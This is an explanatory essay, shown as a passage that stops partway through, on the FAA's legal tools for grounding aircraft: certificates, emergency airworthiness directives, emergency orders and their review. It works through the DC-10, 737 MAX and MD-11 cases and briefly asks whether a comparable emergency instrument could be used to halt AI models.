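# FAA emergency airworthiness directives, emergency orders and type certificate suspension as legal means of halting aircraft, and whether they could be applied to AI models

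## How aircraft are certified and what it takes to stop one flying

On 6 June 1979, the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every US-registered DC-10 airliner, twelve days after one had crashed at Chicago and killed all 271 people on board. Judge Robb (1981) recounted in *British Caledonian Airways Limited, Petitioner, v. Langhorne Bond* that the decision came at 2:20 a.m. It took effect the same day, without a prior hearing.

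The FAA, the federal agency that regulates civil aviation in the United States, approves aircraft designs and certifies the companies that build and fly aircraft. It can also stop a whole type of aircraft from flying within hours, using one of three legal instruments, which are the emergency airworthiness directive, the emergency order and the suspension of a type certificate. These are hard to understand without first knowing how the approval system works.

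### The four certificates

Four FAA approvals stand behind an ordinary airline flight, and as many as four different parties hold them.

A *type certificate* is the FAA's approval of a *type design*, the drawings, specifications and limits that define a model of aircraft, engine or propeller. Section 44704 of title 49 of the United States Code, *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019), requires the FAA to issue the certificate once it finds that the product is "properly designed and manufactured", performs properly, and meets the agency's regulations and minimum standards. The holder is normally the company that designed the product, as McDonnell Douglas was for the DC-10. It may use the design to build aircraft or permit another firm to do so, and a firm without that permission may not start building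 new ones. Engines and propellers have their own type certificates, often held by a company other than the one that designed the airframe.

The FAA estimates that getting a type certificate for a new type of aircraft takes five to nine years. Even the Boeing 737 MAX, which the agency approved as an amendment to the certificate of an older 737, took from January 2012 to March 2017. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the path from first briefing to approved production into seven phases. Early on, the agency fixes the "certification basis", the set of rules that the design has to meet, and the applicant writes plans for showing that it meets each of them. Ground and flight tests come later.

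The FAA delegates some of its checking to qualified people inside the companies, under its supervision, and maintains that it has never let manufacturers certify themselves. *Improving Aircraft Safety*, a National Academies report published in 1980 after the Chicago crash, was less reassuring about this arrangement. It found more technical competence in the industry than in the FAA, and attributed the satisfactory quality of aircraft designs largely to the companies and their delegated engineers. That judgement is old, but Congress has since told the FAA to delegate more. In aviation, the regulator normally depends on the manufacturer's knowledge of its own product.

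A *production certificate* covers manufacture. The FAA issues one after auditing the manufacturer's quality system and finding that the copies it builds will conform to the type certificate. The holder can then obtain airworthiness certificates for the aircraft it builds "without further showing", according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*.

An *airworthiness certificate* allows one individual aircraft to fly. The registered owner applies for it, and the FAA issues it after inspecting the aircraft and finding that it matches the approved design and is fit to fly safely. An *operating certificate* allows an airline to carry passengers or cargo for payment. Its full name is the air carrier operating certificate, and Congress lists it with the other three in section 44702 of the United States Code. It concerns the company's fitness to operate, so an airline can hold one even if it leases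 every aircraft it flies.

Each airworthiness certificate refers back to the type certificate, so a halt can apply to every aircraft of a type at once. Maintenance keeps an aircraft true to its design but cannot correct a fault in that design, so doubt about the design applies to every aircraft built to it. In June 1979, a single type certificate covered the American fleet of 138 DC-10s, according to *DC 10 ban may be lifted today*, a report by the New Zealand news agency NZPA.

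### Rules and orders

In legal terms, the FAA issued an *order* at 2:20 a.m., whereas an airworthiness directive is a *rule*. The difference determines how much process the agency must give the public before it acts.

The terms "rule" and "order" come from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which governs federal agencies generally. Its definitions section, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, defines a rule as an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. An order is an agency's final disposition of any other matter, expressly including licensing. Because a "license" includes a certificate and "licensing" includes suspension, an agency that suspends a type certificate is issuing an order. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal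 body that advises agencies on procedure, explains the reasoning in its guide to the statute, *Administrative Procedure Act*: rule making is essentially legislative and concerned with policy and the future, while adjudication, the process that ends in an order, settles past and present rights and liabilities.

Agencies normally make rules through *notice and comment*. They publish a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, take comments from anyone, and then publish the final text, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Many airworthiness directives go through this process. On 30 July 1979, for instance, the FAA proposed a directive that would have given operators 1,500 flying hours to fit the DC-10 with a more redundant stall warning system, and the accident investigators wrote in support.

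An agency that issues an order deals directly with the affected party. If Congress has required a hearing on the record, the agency must hold something close to a trial. Otherwise, the Administrative Procedure Act requires almost no procedure. A separate statute, 49 U.S.C. § 44709, covers aviation certificates. Before the FAA suspends a certificate, it must tell the holder its reasons and, except in an emergency, hear the holder's answer.

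An airworthiness directive is legally a rule rather than an order, even though it may concern a single model from one manufacturer and often tells owners to do something very specific, such as inspecting a bolt. Part 39 of the FAA's regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), defines directives as "legally enforceable rules", and the FAA publishes each one as an amendment to that part. Directives also work like rules, because they identify a product rather than a person, make no finding about any owner's conduct, and apply to whoever operates the product from then on, including later buyers. ACUS concedes that the line between rules and orders is not always clear, but the words "or particular" in the APA's definition of a rule leave room for one about a single model of aircraft.

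The FAA used both an order and a regulation on 6 June 1979. The order dealt with certificates the FAA had issued. Later that day, the FAA barred foreign-registered DC-10s from American airspace by regulation, because other governments had issued their airworthiness certificates and the FAA could not withdraw them.

### The agency, the board and the courts

The FAA, part of the Department of Transportation, writes the safety standards, issues the certificates and decides whether to stop an aircraft type from flying. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a separate federal agency with two quite different jobs. The better known is to investigate accidents and recommend action, but the NTSB cannot ground aircraft itself. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-79-45 and -46* (1979) is a typical recommendation, sent as a letter to the head of the FAA on 4 June. It confirms a telephone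 call two days earlier in which the Board had urged further inspections of the DC-10.

The Board also hears appeals from companies that object to an FAA order suspending their certificates. It offers a hearing, is free to reject the FAA's version of the facts, and may amend or reverse the order. An appeal ordinarily puts the order on hold. But if the FAA advises the Board that there is an emergency and that safety requires the order to take effect immediately, the order stays in force during the appeal unless the Board finds that no such emergency exists.

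The federal courts of appeals, one level below the Supreme Court, are the next place to seek review. They review the Board's decisions under section 1153 of the United States Code and the FAA's orders directly under section 46110. Anyone with a substantial interest in an FAA order has 60 days to petition either the appeals court in Washington, D.C., or the one for their home region. The judges can pause, change or set aside the order, but they must accept the FAA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

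"Order" has a broader meaning in that section than in the APA. In 1981, Judge Robb and two colleagues used the section's forerunner to review the regulation against foreign DC-10s, and ruled for the airlines that had challenged it. The FAA had withdrawn the regulation on 13 July 1979, after five weeks, but the court took the case anyway because a short grounding will usually end before judges can review it. A court can pause an order much sooner, though Robb quoted an earlier decision saying that courts refuse emergency relief more often than not. Judicial review of a grounding is therefore likely to settle what the FAA may do in future cases, and an airline that wants to resume flying quickly has to persuade the FAA.

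### The three instruments side by side

The FAA sends an *emergency airworthiness directive* directly to owners and operators, and it binds them on receipt, before publication. To skip notice and comment, the FAA needs *good cause*, which the APA recognizes when the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. An *emergency order* under section 46105(c) of the United States Code doesn't need good cause, because that section exempts such orders from the APA's procedures. Under section 44709, the FAA can suspend the type certificate.

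| Instrument | Statute | What the FAA must find | Whom it binds | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency airworthiness directive | 49 U.S.C. 44701, with 14 CFR part 39; 5 U.S.C. 553 for good cause | An unsafe condition in the product that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design; good cause to act without comment | Anyone who operates the product | Court of appeals |
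| Emergency order | 49 U.S.C. 46105(c) | In the opinion of the head of the FAA, an emergency in air safety that requires immediate action | Those whom the order covers | Court of appeals |
| Suspension of a type certificate | 49 U.S.C. 44709 | After an investigation, that safety and the public interest require it; for immediate effect, also an emergency | The certificate holder, normally the designer | NTSB, then court of appeals |

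For any of these findings, the FAA has to show only that the product or the situation is dangerous enough, not that the manufacturer broke a rule or that an airline was careless. A single order can also fall under more than one row. The order of 6 June 1979 cited the forerunners of both section 44709 and section 46105(c). It suspended the type certificate and ended the effect of the individual aircraft's airworthiness certificates.

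### The terms for AI models

These aviation rules do not mention artificial intelligence, and considering whether they could apply to it requires a few terms. A *foundation model* is a general AI model on which people build many different applications. One model may be used in a coding assistant, a customer-service line and a tutoring app. Its *weights* are the learned numbers that make it up. Training produces them as a set of computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model.

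The *developer* is the organisation that trains a model, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it in a product or service. A bank that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model is a deployer. OpenAI is both, because it also runs ChatGPT on its own models. Many developers keep their weights on servers they control and sell access to the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, and the developer has no technical means of controlling a copy once it has been downloaded.

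An AI developer resembles the holder of a type certificate, and a deployer resembles an airline. Model weights fit the comparison less neatly. An aircraft is separate from its design drawings, but a file of weights is both the definition of the model and the working article, and it can be copied at almost no cost. Another difference is that aviation law already had certificates, registered owners and a settled idea of airworthiness before the emergency of June 1979. The question is whether a regulator could use a comparable instrument to legally require everyone running an AI model to stop within hours, without a hearing.

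## What counts as an unsafe condition

Under section 39.5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive only after finding that an unsafe condition exists in the product and that the condition is "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same ...". The second finding justifies a rule for a whole type because it distinguishes a shared fault from one owner's maintenance mistake.

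Neither Congress nor the FAA's regulations define "unsafe condition", as Judge Rogers noted in *Airmotive Engineering Corporation and Engine Components International, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018), a challenge to a directive on engine cylinders. No law sets a failure rate or a number of deaths at which a product becomes unsafe. The FAA has decided how much risk is too much, mostly in internal orders and handbooks.

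### How the FAA measures risk

A case may begin with an accident, a manufacturing fault that got past inspection, or something odd a mechanic notices during maintenance. Type certificate holders must also tell the FAA about any failure, malfunction or defect they learn of in their products, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. FAA engineers first make a quick judgement without calculations. If the condition looks urgent, the agency acts and does the full analysis later, so it can issue a directive while the cause is still unknown.

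The FAA's general risk policy, Order 8040.4A, uses a matrix. An engineer rates the severity of a failure's consequences and its likelihood, each on a five-level scale. Each pair of ratings corresponds to a risk that is acceptable, acceptable with mitigation, or unacceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the FAA has to develop further safety controls.

For airliners and business jets the agency has a more numerical method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). It dates from 2011, and in March 2025 the FAA published a revised handbook in draft, as the parts makers' trade association noted in MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). The method follows a chain of events from a fault to a fatal accident and multiplies the terms:

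*fleet risk = expected number of faults × chance that a fault leads to an accident × deaths per accident*

The first term comes from the fault's rate per flight hour and the fleet's remaining flight hours. The last is the number of people exposed multiplied by the share who would probably die, which the FAA estimates from past accidents. A second measure, individual risk, is the chance that a given person on board dies in an hour of flight. It leaves out the size of the fleet and the number of people on board.

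The FAA's draft *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* works through an invented case. Capacitors in a cabin entertainment unit have short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours, or about once per million hours, and one burned through its container. If the fleet flies another ten million hours with 150 people on each aircraft, about ten more short circuits will follow. Even if only one in 500 caused a crash that killed everyone on board, the fleet risk would be about three deaths, which is the handbook's guideline for treating a condition as a safety issue. The individual risk would reach its guideline only if about one short circuit in ten caused such a crash. For a large fleet, then, the fleet-risk guideline is usually the stricter one.

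| What the FAA estimates | Guideline in the draft handbook | What the FAA uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths over the fleet's remaining life if the FAA requires no fix | 3 | Deciding whether there is a safety issue |
| Risk to one person per flight hour if the FAA requires no fix | 1 in 10 million | Deciding whether there is a safety issue |
| Deaths while the fix is under way | 3, or 1 if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident | Deciding how long the fix may take |
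| Risk to one person per flight hour while the fix is under way | 1 in 1 million | Considering urgent action |
| Risk to one person per flight hour while the fix is under way | 1 in 100,000 | Keeping the aircraft out of passenger service altogether |

When fewer than 150 people are exposed, the FAA counts "weighted events" instead of deaths. An accident that kills everyone on board counts as one, and an accident that kills half of them counts as a half. The guideline is 0.02, which is three deaths divided by 150 people. The 2011 handbook used the weighted figure for all airliners when judging lifetime risk, but had the same three hourly rates. The National Academies' *Overview of TARAM* (2022) puts the average risk of death for a passenger on an American airliner at around 1 in 100 million per flight hour. The calculation depends on counts of faults and hours flown, and a regulator of AI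 models would need some substitute for these.

The Corrective Action Review Board decides how to act on the results. It may conclude that no unsafe condition exists, propose a directive for public comment, adopt one immediately and take comments afterwards, or choose an emergency directive if the risk is unacceptably high. The draft handbook calls the numbers guidelines that do not "limit or compel safety action", although it expects risk to be the main consideration. The FAA's Seattle office, which dealt with the 737 MAX, had a "wild card" criterion in its 2021 manual. Engineers could use it to propose that a condition was unsafe even if it met none of the other criteria, for example because it gave the crew too much to do at a busy moment.

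Only the FAA Administrator can ground an aircraft type, and the National Academies found that the FAA gives its engineers no specific threshold for recommending a grounding. The Academies' committee thought this was right. That view is defensible because no formula can anticipate every emergency, but it leaves the most drastic decision with the least written guidance.

### How much evidence a court requires

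Airmotive made replacement cylinders for the piston engines of small aircraft. Some of the cylinder heads came off their barrels in flight. The FAA proposed a directive in August 2013, revised it after mostly hostile comments, and in August 2016 ordered owners to remove the cylinders in phases. Airmotive asked the appeals court in Washington, D.C., to make the FAA reassess the risk.

The FAA had used the matrix to rate the severity of a separation as "hazardous", the second-highest level, because the engine loses about 20% of its power, vibration can damage other components and start a fire, and a twin-engine aircraft is left with uneven thrust. Airmotive replied that other FAA guidelines class a partial loss of power as "minor", and that pilots had landed safely after its cylinders failed. On the first point, the FAA answered that losing 20% of the power cuts the rate of climb by 40%. Rogers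 accepted this answer and added that the agency has many analytical tools, so an event may be minor in one context and contribute to a hazardous rating in another. This gives the FAA considerable freedom to choose how it measures severity.

The FAA calculated that about 1 in 1,000 of the cylinders failed. This gave a single-engine aircraft with six of them about a 1 in 166 chance of a failure, and a twin with twelve about a 1 in 83 chance. These figures are proportions of aircraft in service, not the risk on any one flight. The agency rated the likelihood of such a failure as "remote", meaning that it expected failures to be infrequent, but a failure rated both hazardous and remote was still unacceptable on the matrix.

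Airmotive's rival figure was 0.62 in 1,000, from 23 separations among 37,000 cylinders. The court preferred the FAA's counts of both separations and cylinders. Airmotive had made about 43,000 cylinders, but an earlier directive would remove some 35% of them, leaving about 28,000. There were 33 confirmed separations, and the earlier directive had dealt with four, leaving 29. Dividing 29 by 28,000 gives about 1 in 1,000. Airmotive's own technical report weakened its case by counting 29 separations and up to 27,000 affected cylinders. The dispute may not have mattered much, because even at 0.62 in 1,000, about one single-engine aircraft in 270 would have had a cylinder separate.

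The comparison with other manufacturers was more important. Airmotive's cylinders failed at a rate at least 32 times that of the original maker's, and the FAA blamed two design faults, too tight a curve inside the head and too loose a fit between the head and barrel. The agency also relied on two in-flight fires and two fatal accidents, none of which involved Airmotive's cylinders. Airmotive argued that the FAA needed evidence about Airmotive's own cylinders to issue a directive against them.

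Rogers disagreed, partly because section 39.5 requires the FAA to ask whether a condition is likely to develop in other products of the same type design, which makes comparison part of the test. This argument is not very strong, because it is far from obvious that one company's cylinder is of the same type design as another's. The court's other reasons are better. Airmotive's cylinder was a replacement part that did the same job as the original, and the company had given no reason to think that its cylinder heads did less harm when they separated than other makers' did. The FAA took the failure rate from data on Airmotive's own cylinders, and used the other makers' cylinders to show what a separation can do to an aircraft and how rare separations ought to be.

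A product can therefore be legally unsafe before it has killed anyone, if experience with similar products has shown what its failure would cause. The court also required very little certainty, upholding the finding because it was supported by "substantial evidence", meaning evidence a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. However, the FAA had collected that evidence over three years and several rounds of public comment, and it will have much less to show a court after an emergency.

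### Cracks found on a different model

In August 2026, the FAA ordered airlines to inspect 471 American-registered Boeing 737 MAX jets for cracks that nobody had yet found on a MAX. The cracks had been found on the older generation of 737s, in a metal sheet called a bear strap that reinforces the fuselage around a door. Boeing traced them to high stress at the corner of the door opening. If such cracks grow, the structure may no longer carry the greatest loads expected in service.

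The FAA proposed the directive in November 2025 in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025). It acknowledged that no cracks had been reported on the MAX, but reasoned that the newer generation was susceptible to the same cracking because the two generations have "a similar design and build process". The affected MAX models still had no known cracks when the rule became final, according to ABC News' *FAA orders crack inspections for hundreds of Boeing 737 Max jets* (2026).

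It isn't immediately clear how this satisfies a regulation that requires an unsafe condition to *exist* in the product. The condition may exist in the older 737s and be likely to develop in the MAX, which the FAA approved as an amendment to an older 737's certificate. Or the condition in the MAX may be the highly stressed corner itself, with cracks only its expected result. The FAA found that the condition was likely to exist or develop on other products of the same type design, without choosing between these readings. Either reading goes further than *Airmotive*, where the cylinders in question had failed. But the engineering inference is sound, because the newer jets have had less time to crack and a MAX with the same corner under the same load should eventually crack in the same place.

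Boeing supported the rule, but the Foundation for Aviation Safety asked why the inspections were not due much sooner if a crack is serious enough to ground an aircraft as soon as someone finds it. The FAA replied in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026) that the intervals allow several chances to find a crack before it reaches a critical length. The first inspection takes an hour and costs about $85 per aircraft. The directive took effect on 10 September, more than nine months after the proposal.

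That timetable was reasonable because the cracks grew slowly. The FAA can find an unsafe condition on quite indirect evidence when the remedy is a cheap inspection, and section 39.5 does not require stronger evidence when the remedy is a grounding.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had misreported the angle at which the wing met the air. In response, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals with the FAA's approval.

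The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive on 7 November, nine days after the crash. The directive required crews to follow an existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, the tail surface that tilts the nose up or down, and listed nine signs that might accompany the fault. One was an alert that did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. The directive didn't mention MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from a draft, and later explained that an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. The fleet kept flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

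On 3 December, FAA engineers completed a TARAM analysis of the fault. Congress released the analysis a year later. *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (Marco News, 2019) reports that it predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of a fleet expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* puts the predicted deaths at more than 2,900. It gives the fleet's life as 30 years, while the newspaper gives it as 45. The figures may differ because the method in the TARAM handbook adds the years of production to the working life of the last aircraft built.

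Sources also differ on whether the forecast allowed for the November directive. FlightGlobal quotes the committee's statement that the crashes would follow if the flaw were "left uncorrected", which could mean no action at all. The committee's final report says the forecast was for more than 15 crashes without a fix to MCAS, even with the directive in force. This reading is more likely, because the analysis assumed that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly, and crews got their instructions for responding from the directive.

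Under the FAA's 2011 handbook, 0.02 weighted events was reason to consider corrective action. The predicted result of 15 crashes with no survivors was more than 700 times that. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents, and asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX immediately.

But the lifetime total is a poor measure of the risk in the months before a fix was ready. The FAA already accepted that MCAS needed a permanent fix and expected one by July 2019. Its Administrator, Steve Dickson, said the purpose of the analysis was to determine how quickly to require the fix. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15.4 crashes amount to about one in every 9,400 aircraft-years. The worldwide fleet had grown to only 387 by March 2019. Four hundred aircraft flying from December to July would accumulate about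 270 aircraft-years, which at the FAA's rate means roughly a 3% chance of another crash and about five expected deaths. The 2011 guideline for deaths while a fix is under way was three. On these rough figures the MAX exceeded that guideline, but not by enough for the handbook to clearly call for a grounding.

One other published figure seems to support this, but it is hard to interpret. According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported a risk of 2.68 fatalities per million flight hours. If that is the risk to one passenger, it falls between the level for urgent action and the level at which an aircraft should not carry passengers. But at that risk, 4,800 aircraft would have 15 crashes within months rather than decades, so the figure probably counts everyone killed or describes only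 the most dangerous flights.

The assumption about pilots was the weak point. The TARAM formula multiplies all its other terms by the chance that a fault leads to an accident. If 10 in 100 crews, rather than 1 in 100, had been likely to fail, the chance of a second crash before July would have been about one in four.

The FAA had little basis for its optimism. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House Transportation Committee that a faulty sensor gave pilots very different cues from an ordinary runaway stabilizer, which slowed their diagnosis. She said the directive should have required training on MCAS. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the Inspector General found in a later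 review that the FAA lacked quantifiable data on how pilots react to abnormal situations.

An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, bringing the deaths in the two accidents to 346. The FAA grounded the type three days later, after another TARAM analysis supported doing so.

Dickson defended the earlier decision at a hearing in December 2019. Aerospace America reported that the agency had believed the emergency directive was sufficient, and Dickson told the committee that the FAA "really didn't know" the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time. In later written answers, he said the FAA had concluded by the time of the directive that the permanent remedy was a design change to MCAS, which is difficult to reconcile with his defence. Boeing argued more convincingly that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process.

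If so, the choice of remedy failed, and it's hard to fault section 39.5. The FAA correctly found an unsafe condition within nine days, on evidence from a single crash. But the regulation does not say when a new procedure is enough and when aircraft must stop flying, so the choice depended on a risk estimate, which in turn depended on a guess about pilots. The FAA's method also made that guess look more certain than it was. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), the FAA's guidance compared single best estimates of risk with the guidelines and did not fully account for uncertainty. A range of 3% to 25% for the chance of another crash within eight months would have been much harder to accept than a single reassuring number.

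It is also unclear whether the estimate reached anyone who could have ordered a grounding. The Seattle review board saw it on 11 December 2018. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's most senior safety official, later told the House Transportation Committee's staff that he was unfamiliar with the details, and the agency refused to say who else knew about it. Only the Administrator can ground a type, so an alarming analysis that goes no further than a regional board can lead to a directive but not to a grounding.

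The Inspector General has since recommended that the FAA document how it makes decisions such as whether to ground a fleet, and that it revise the TARAM handbook. HSToday reported that the agency agreed to both. The draft handbook sets a limit of one expected death when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident, which was exactly the MAX's situation in December 2018. The rough estimate of five deaths would have been several times that limit, although the Administrator could still have let the aircraft fly.

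## Emergency airworthiness directives and how they are issued

When the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it issues an airworthiness directive in one of three ways, depending on how long it can wait before requiring action.

| Route | When the FAA uses it | Public comment | When it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal, then final rule | The condition can wait for comments | Before the FAA adopts the rule | On the effective date in the published rule |
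| Immediately adopted final rule | The condition is urgent but can wait for publication in the Federal Register | Afterwards | On the effective date in the published rule |
| Emergency directive | The condition is an immediate risk to flight and cannot wait even for publication | Afterwards | On receipt; for anyone who has not received it, on the effective date in the published rule |

The FAA most often starts with a proposal, as it did for the cracks around the 737 MAX's doors. It adopts a rule immediately when operators must deal with a condition before the FAA could finish collecting comments. An emergency directive also avoids the wait for a published rule to take effect. That wait is only days or weeks, but a large airline fleet makes thousands of flights in that time.

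All three routes rest on part 39 of the Code of Federal Regulations and on two sections of title 49. Section 44701 empowers the FAA to make the regulations it finds necessary for safety in air commerce, and section 40113 gives it a general power to make rules and issue orders to carry out its duties. The agency can act without a special emergency statute if it has good cause to skip public comment and a way to notify the people it wants to bind.

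### From a report to a signature

Once the Corrective Action Review Board decides that a reported fault calls for a directive, FAA staff follow the agency's *Airworthiness Directives Manual*. A draft revision, intended to replace the 2010 edition, describes the current steps.

An engineer first fills in a worksheet describing the unsafe condition and the aircraft affected. Three people sign it: the engineer's manager, the head of the certification branch, and a specialist from the division that evaluates how aircraft are operated and maintained. If the fault came from the factory, the office that oversees the manufacturer signs too. Engineers may ask the manufacturer for facts, such as which aircraft contain a given part, but they may not show the manufacturer any of the draft.

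FAA Order 8040.1D, in force since May 2025, leaves the substance of an airworthiness directive to the aviation safety staff and requires the Chief Counsel's office to approve its form and legality, with no exception for emergencies.

The lawyers' advice matters most when a directive contains both a quick remedy and a slow one. Suppose operators should inspect a part before the next flight and replace it within a year. The inspection can go into an emergency directive, but a year leaves time for public comment, so the FAA normally has to propose the replacement separately. The manual's term for including the slow remedy in the emergency directive is "bootstrapping". The need for a separate proposal is one reason the FAA labels many emergency directives "interim action" and follows some of them with a second rule.

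A directive that grounds aircraft needs one more approval. The manual classes these directives as "sensitive", along with those that affect a large fleet or follow a well-publicized accident. For a sensitive directive, staff write an alert to the Executive Director of the Aircraft Certification Service, the part of the FAA that approves designs. They may not release the directive until the Executive Director or a stand-in approves the alert.

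A division director signs the directive and may delegate that power to a deputy, but no further. A deputy director signed the published version of the directive that grounded the MD-11 in 2025. The principle that only the Administrator can ground an aircraft type therefore describes the source of the authority more accurately than it describes who signs, because standing delegations have passed the Administrator's power down. The alert gives senior officials a chance to intervene before an engineer's proposal stops a fleet.

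### From a signature to a binding rule

Within 24 hours of receiving the signed directive, a distribution office publishes it in the FAA's online database and notifies subscribers and foreign aviation authorities. It emails the airlines that operate the aircraft and posts a copy to every affected owner in the national aircraft registry. For small aeroplanes and helicopters, the manual lists the letter to the owner but not the email to operators. If the FAA expects to sign a directive at a weekend, it has to warn the office so that somebody is there to send it.

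The directive binds each recipient on receipt, because the recipient then has *actual notice*. The FAA's draft manual leaves it unclear whether email, the fastest way to reach an airline, is enough. According to the manual, people who do not physically receive the directive in person or by US mail need not comply, "even if they hear about it". But the manual also defines actual notice more broadly, as being made aware of something directly, and an airline that had opened the email would struggle to argue that it was unaware.

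The FAA must publish an emergency directive in the Federal Register as soon as possible and within 30 days, unless it replaces the directive immediately. From its effective date, the published rule binds everyone, including owners who were not sent the directive. The published text must be identical to the one already sent, apart from small corrections and standard passages such as the estimate of costs. Otherwise, owners who had received the first version would have to follow different requirements from those who had not. If the FAA has changed its mind about the remedy, it must issue a new directive that replaces the old one.

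The FAA invites comments only when it publishes the rule, and it may amend the rule in response. Before publication, the aircraft's operators must obey the rule without a formal opportunity to comment on it.

### The MD-11 in November 2025

On 4 November 2025, UPS flight 2976, an MD-11 cargo jet, lost its left engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. The pylon, which attaches the engine to the wing, came off with it. The aircraft crashed, killing its three pilots and 12 people on the ground.

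Late on Friday 7 November, UPS announced that it was grounding its MD-11s on the advice of Boeing, which had bought the aircraft's maker, McDonnell Douglas, in the 1990s. FedEx did the same. Boeing said its safety review had suggested a need for "additional engineering analysis", according to iTiger's *FAA Orders Grounding of MD-11 Planes After Kentucky Crash*. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day, four days after the Kentucky crash.

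The directive turned a voluntary grounding into a legal requirement. Michigan Public's *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded* (2025) reports that UPS and FedEx had decided to stop flying their MD-11s before the FAA acted, and Broderick's *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues* describes the agency as mandating a grounding that Boeing had recommended. The directive also bound other airlines with MD-11s, and it took away the airlines' power to decide when to resume flying. The FAA's draft manual supports acting even when a manufacturer promises that every aircraft already complies, because the unsafe design remains approved and an owner could later undo the fix.

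The FAA knew very little about the cause, which its directive described as "currently under investigation". The paragraph headed "Unsafe Condition" described only the accident and its possible result, the loss of "continued safe flight and landing", and gave no failure rate or estimate of risk. One lost engine also does not prove that other aircraft share a fault. When a DC-10 lost its left engine and pylon at Chicago in 1979, investigators traced the separation to damage done during maintenance. In 2025, the FAA had to decide before it could know whether maintenance damage was the cause again.

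That decision was still easier than the one about the 737 MAX in November 2018, when instructions to pilots seemed a plausible alternative to a grounding. Nobody could write a procedure for pilots to follow after an engine tears off the wing. UPS later told investigators that "the crash was inevitable" once the pylon had separated.

The directive prohibited further flight until operators had inspected each aircraft and made any necessary repairs, using a method approved by a named FAA office. On 8 November, that office had not approved a method, and the FAA acknowledged that it had no definitive data to estimate the cost of the inspection or repairs. The directive's wording let the agency ground the fleet before it knew the remedy, and end the grounding later by approving a method, without first repealing the rule.

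The directive also restricted special flight permits, which ordinarily allow an owner to fly a non-compliant aircraft to a repair site. MD-11 operators could get one only if the same FAA office agreed. This restriction makes sense when the suspected fault could destroy the aircraft on its next take-off, but it also made repairs more awkward. Kulisch reports in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* that FedEx planned to remove the pylons wherever its aircraft were parked around the world and ship them to Memphis and Indianapolis to be repaired.

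The published version appeared on 14 November and took effect for everyone else on 1 December. It covered 109 American-registered aircraft, many of them no longer flying, since only about 70 MD-11 freighters were in operation worldwide. The FAA certified in it that the rule was not a "significant regulatory action". A rule can count as significant if it is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, and significant rules normally go to the White House budget office for review. According to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*, the grounding could cost FedEx alone up to $175 million. The FAA could not have known that figure four days after a crash, and it would have been wrong to keep the aircraft flying while it found out. Still, an emergency directive can impose very large costs with much less outside scrutiny than a slower rule gets.

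### The extension to the DC-10 and MD-10

On 14 November, the day the first directive appeared in print, the FAA replaced it with another emergency directive, AD 2025-23-53, which kept the MD-11 grounded and also grounded the DC-10 and the MD-10, a DC-10 with a modernized cockpit. This raised the number of American-registered aircraft covered from 109 to 167. According to Airways (2025), few DC-10s and MD-10s were still active, and none were in regular passenger service. Most carried cargo or did specialist work such as fighting fires.

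The FAA explained that it had determined the additional models were "subject to the same unsafe condition", and that their engine-pylon structure was similar in design to the MD-11's. It did not report a crack or any other fault in a DC-10, and said the cause of the Louisville accident was still under investigation.

It is odd to find the same unsafe condition in a second group of aircraft before anyone has established what the condition is. The FAA's inference depends entirely on where the failure happened. If the MD-11's pylon broke because of its design, a similar pylon might break too, but the similarity would prove nothing if a mechanic had damaged that particular pylon. The FAA's position is reasonable as a precaution, and the MD-11 and the DC-10 share a type certificate, so "the same type design" is a natural description of them. But the FAA required much less evidence here than for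 its directive on Airmotive's cylinders, for which it spent three years comparing failure rates.

The FAA would probably defend the difference by noting that it called both groundings interim. A weakly supported rule does less harm if it lasts only until better evidence arrives, which took six months for the MD-11.

### What the investigation found and how the MD-11 returned

In its preliminary findings, the NTSB pointed to fatigue cracks in the pylon structure. Investigators then focused on a steel bearing and the metal sleeve around it, deep inside the engine mount. When these parts fail, the lugs that hold the engine to the wing can break. Mechanics can hardly see the bearing without removing the engine.

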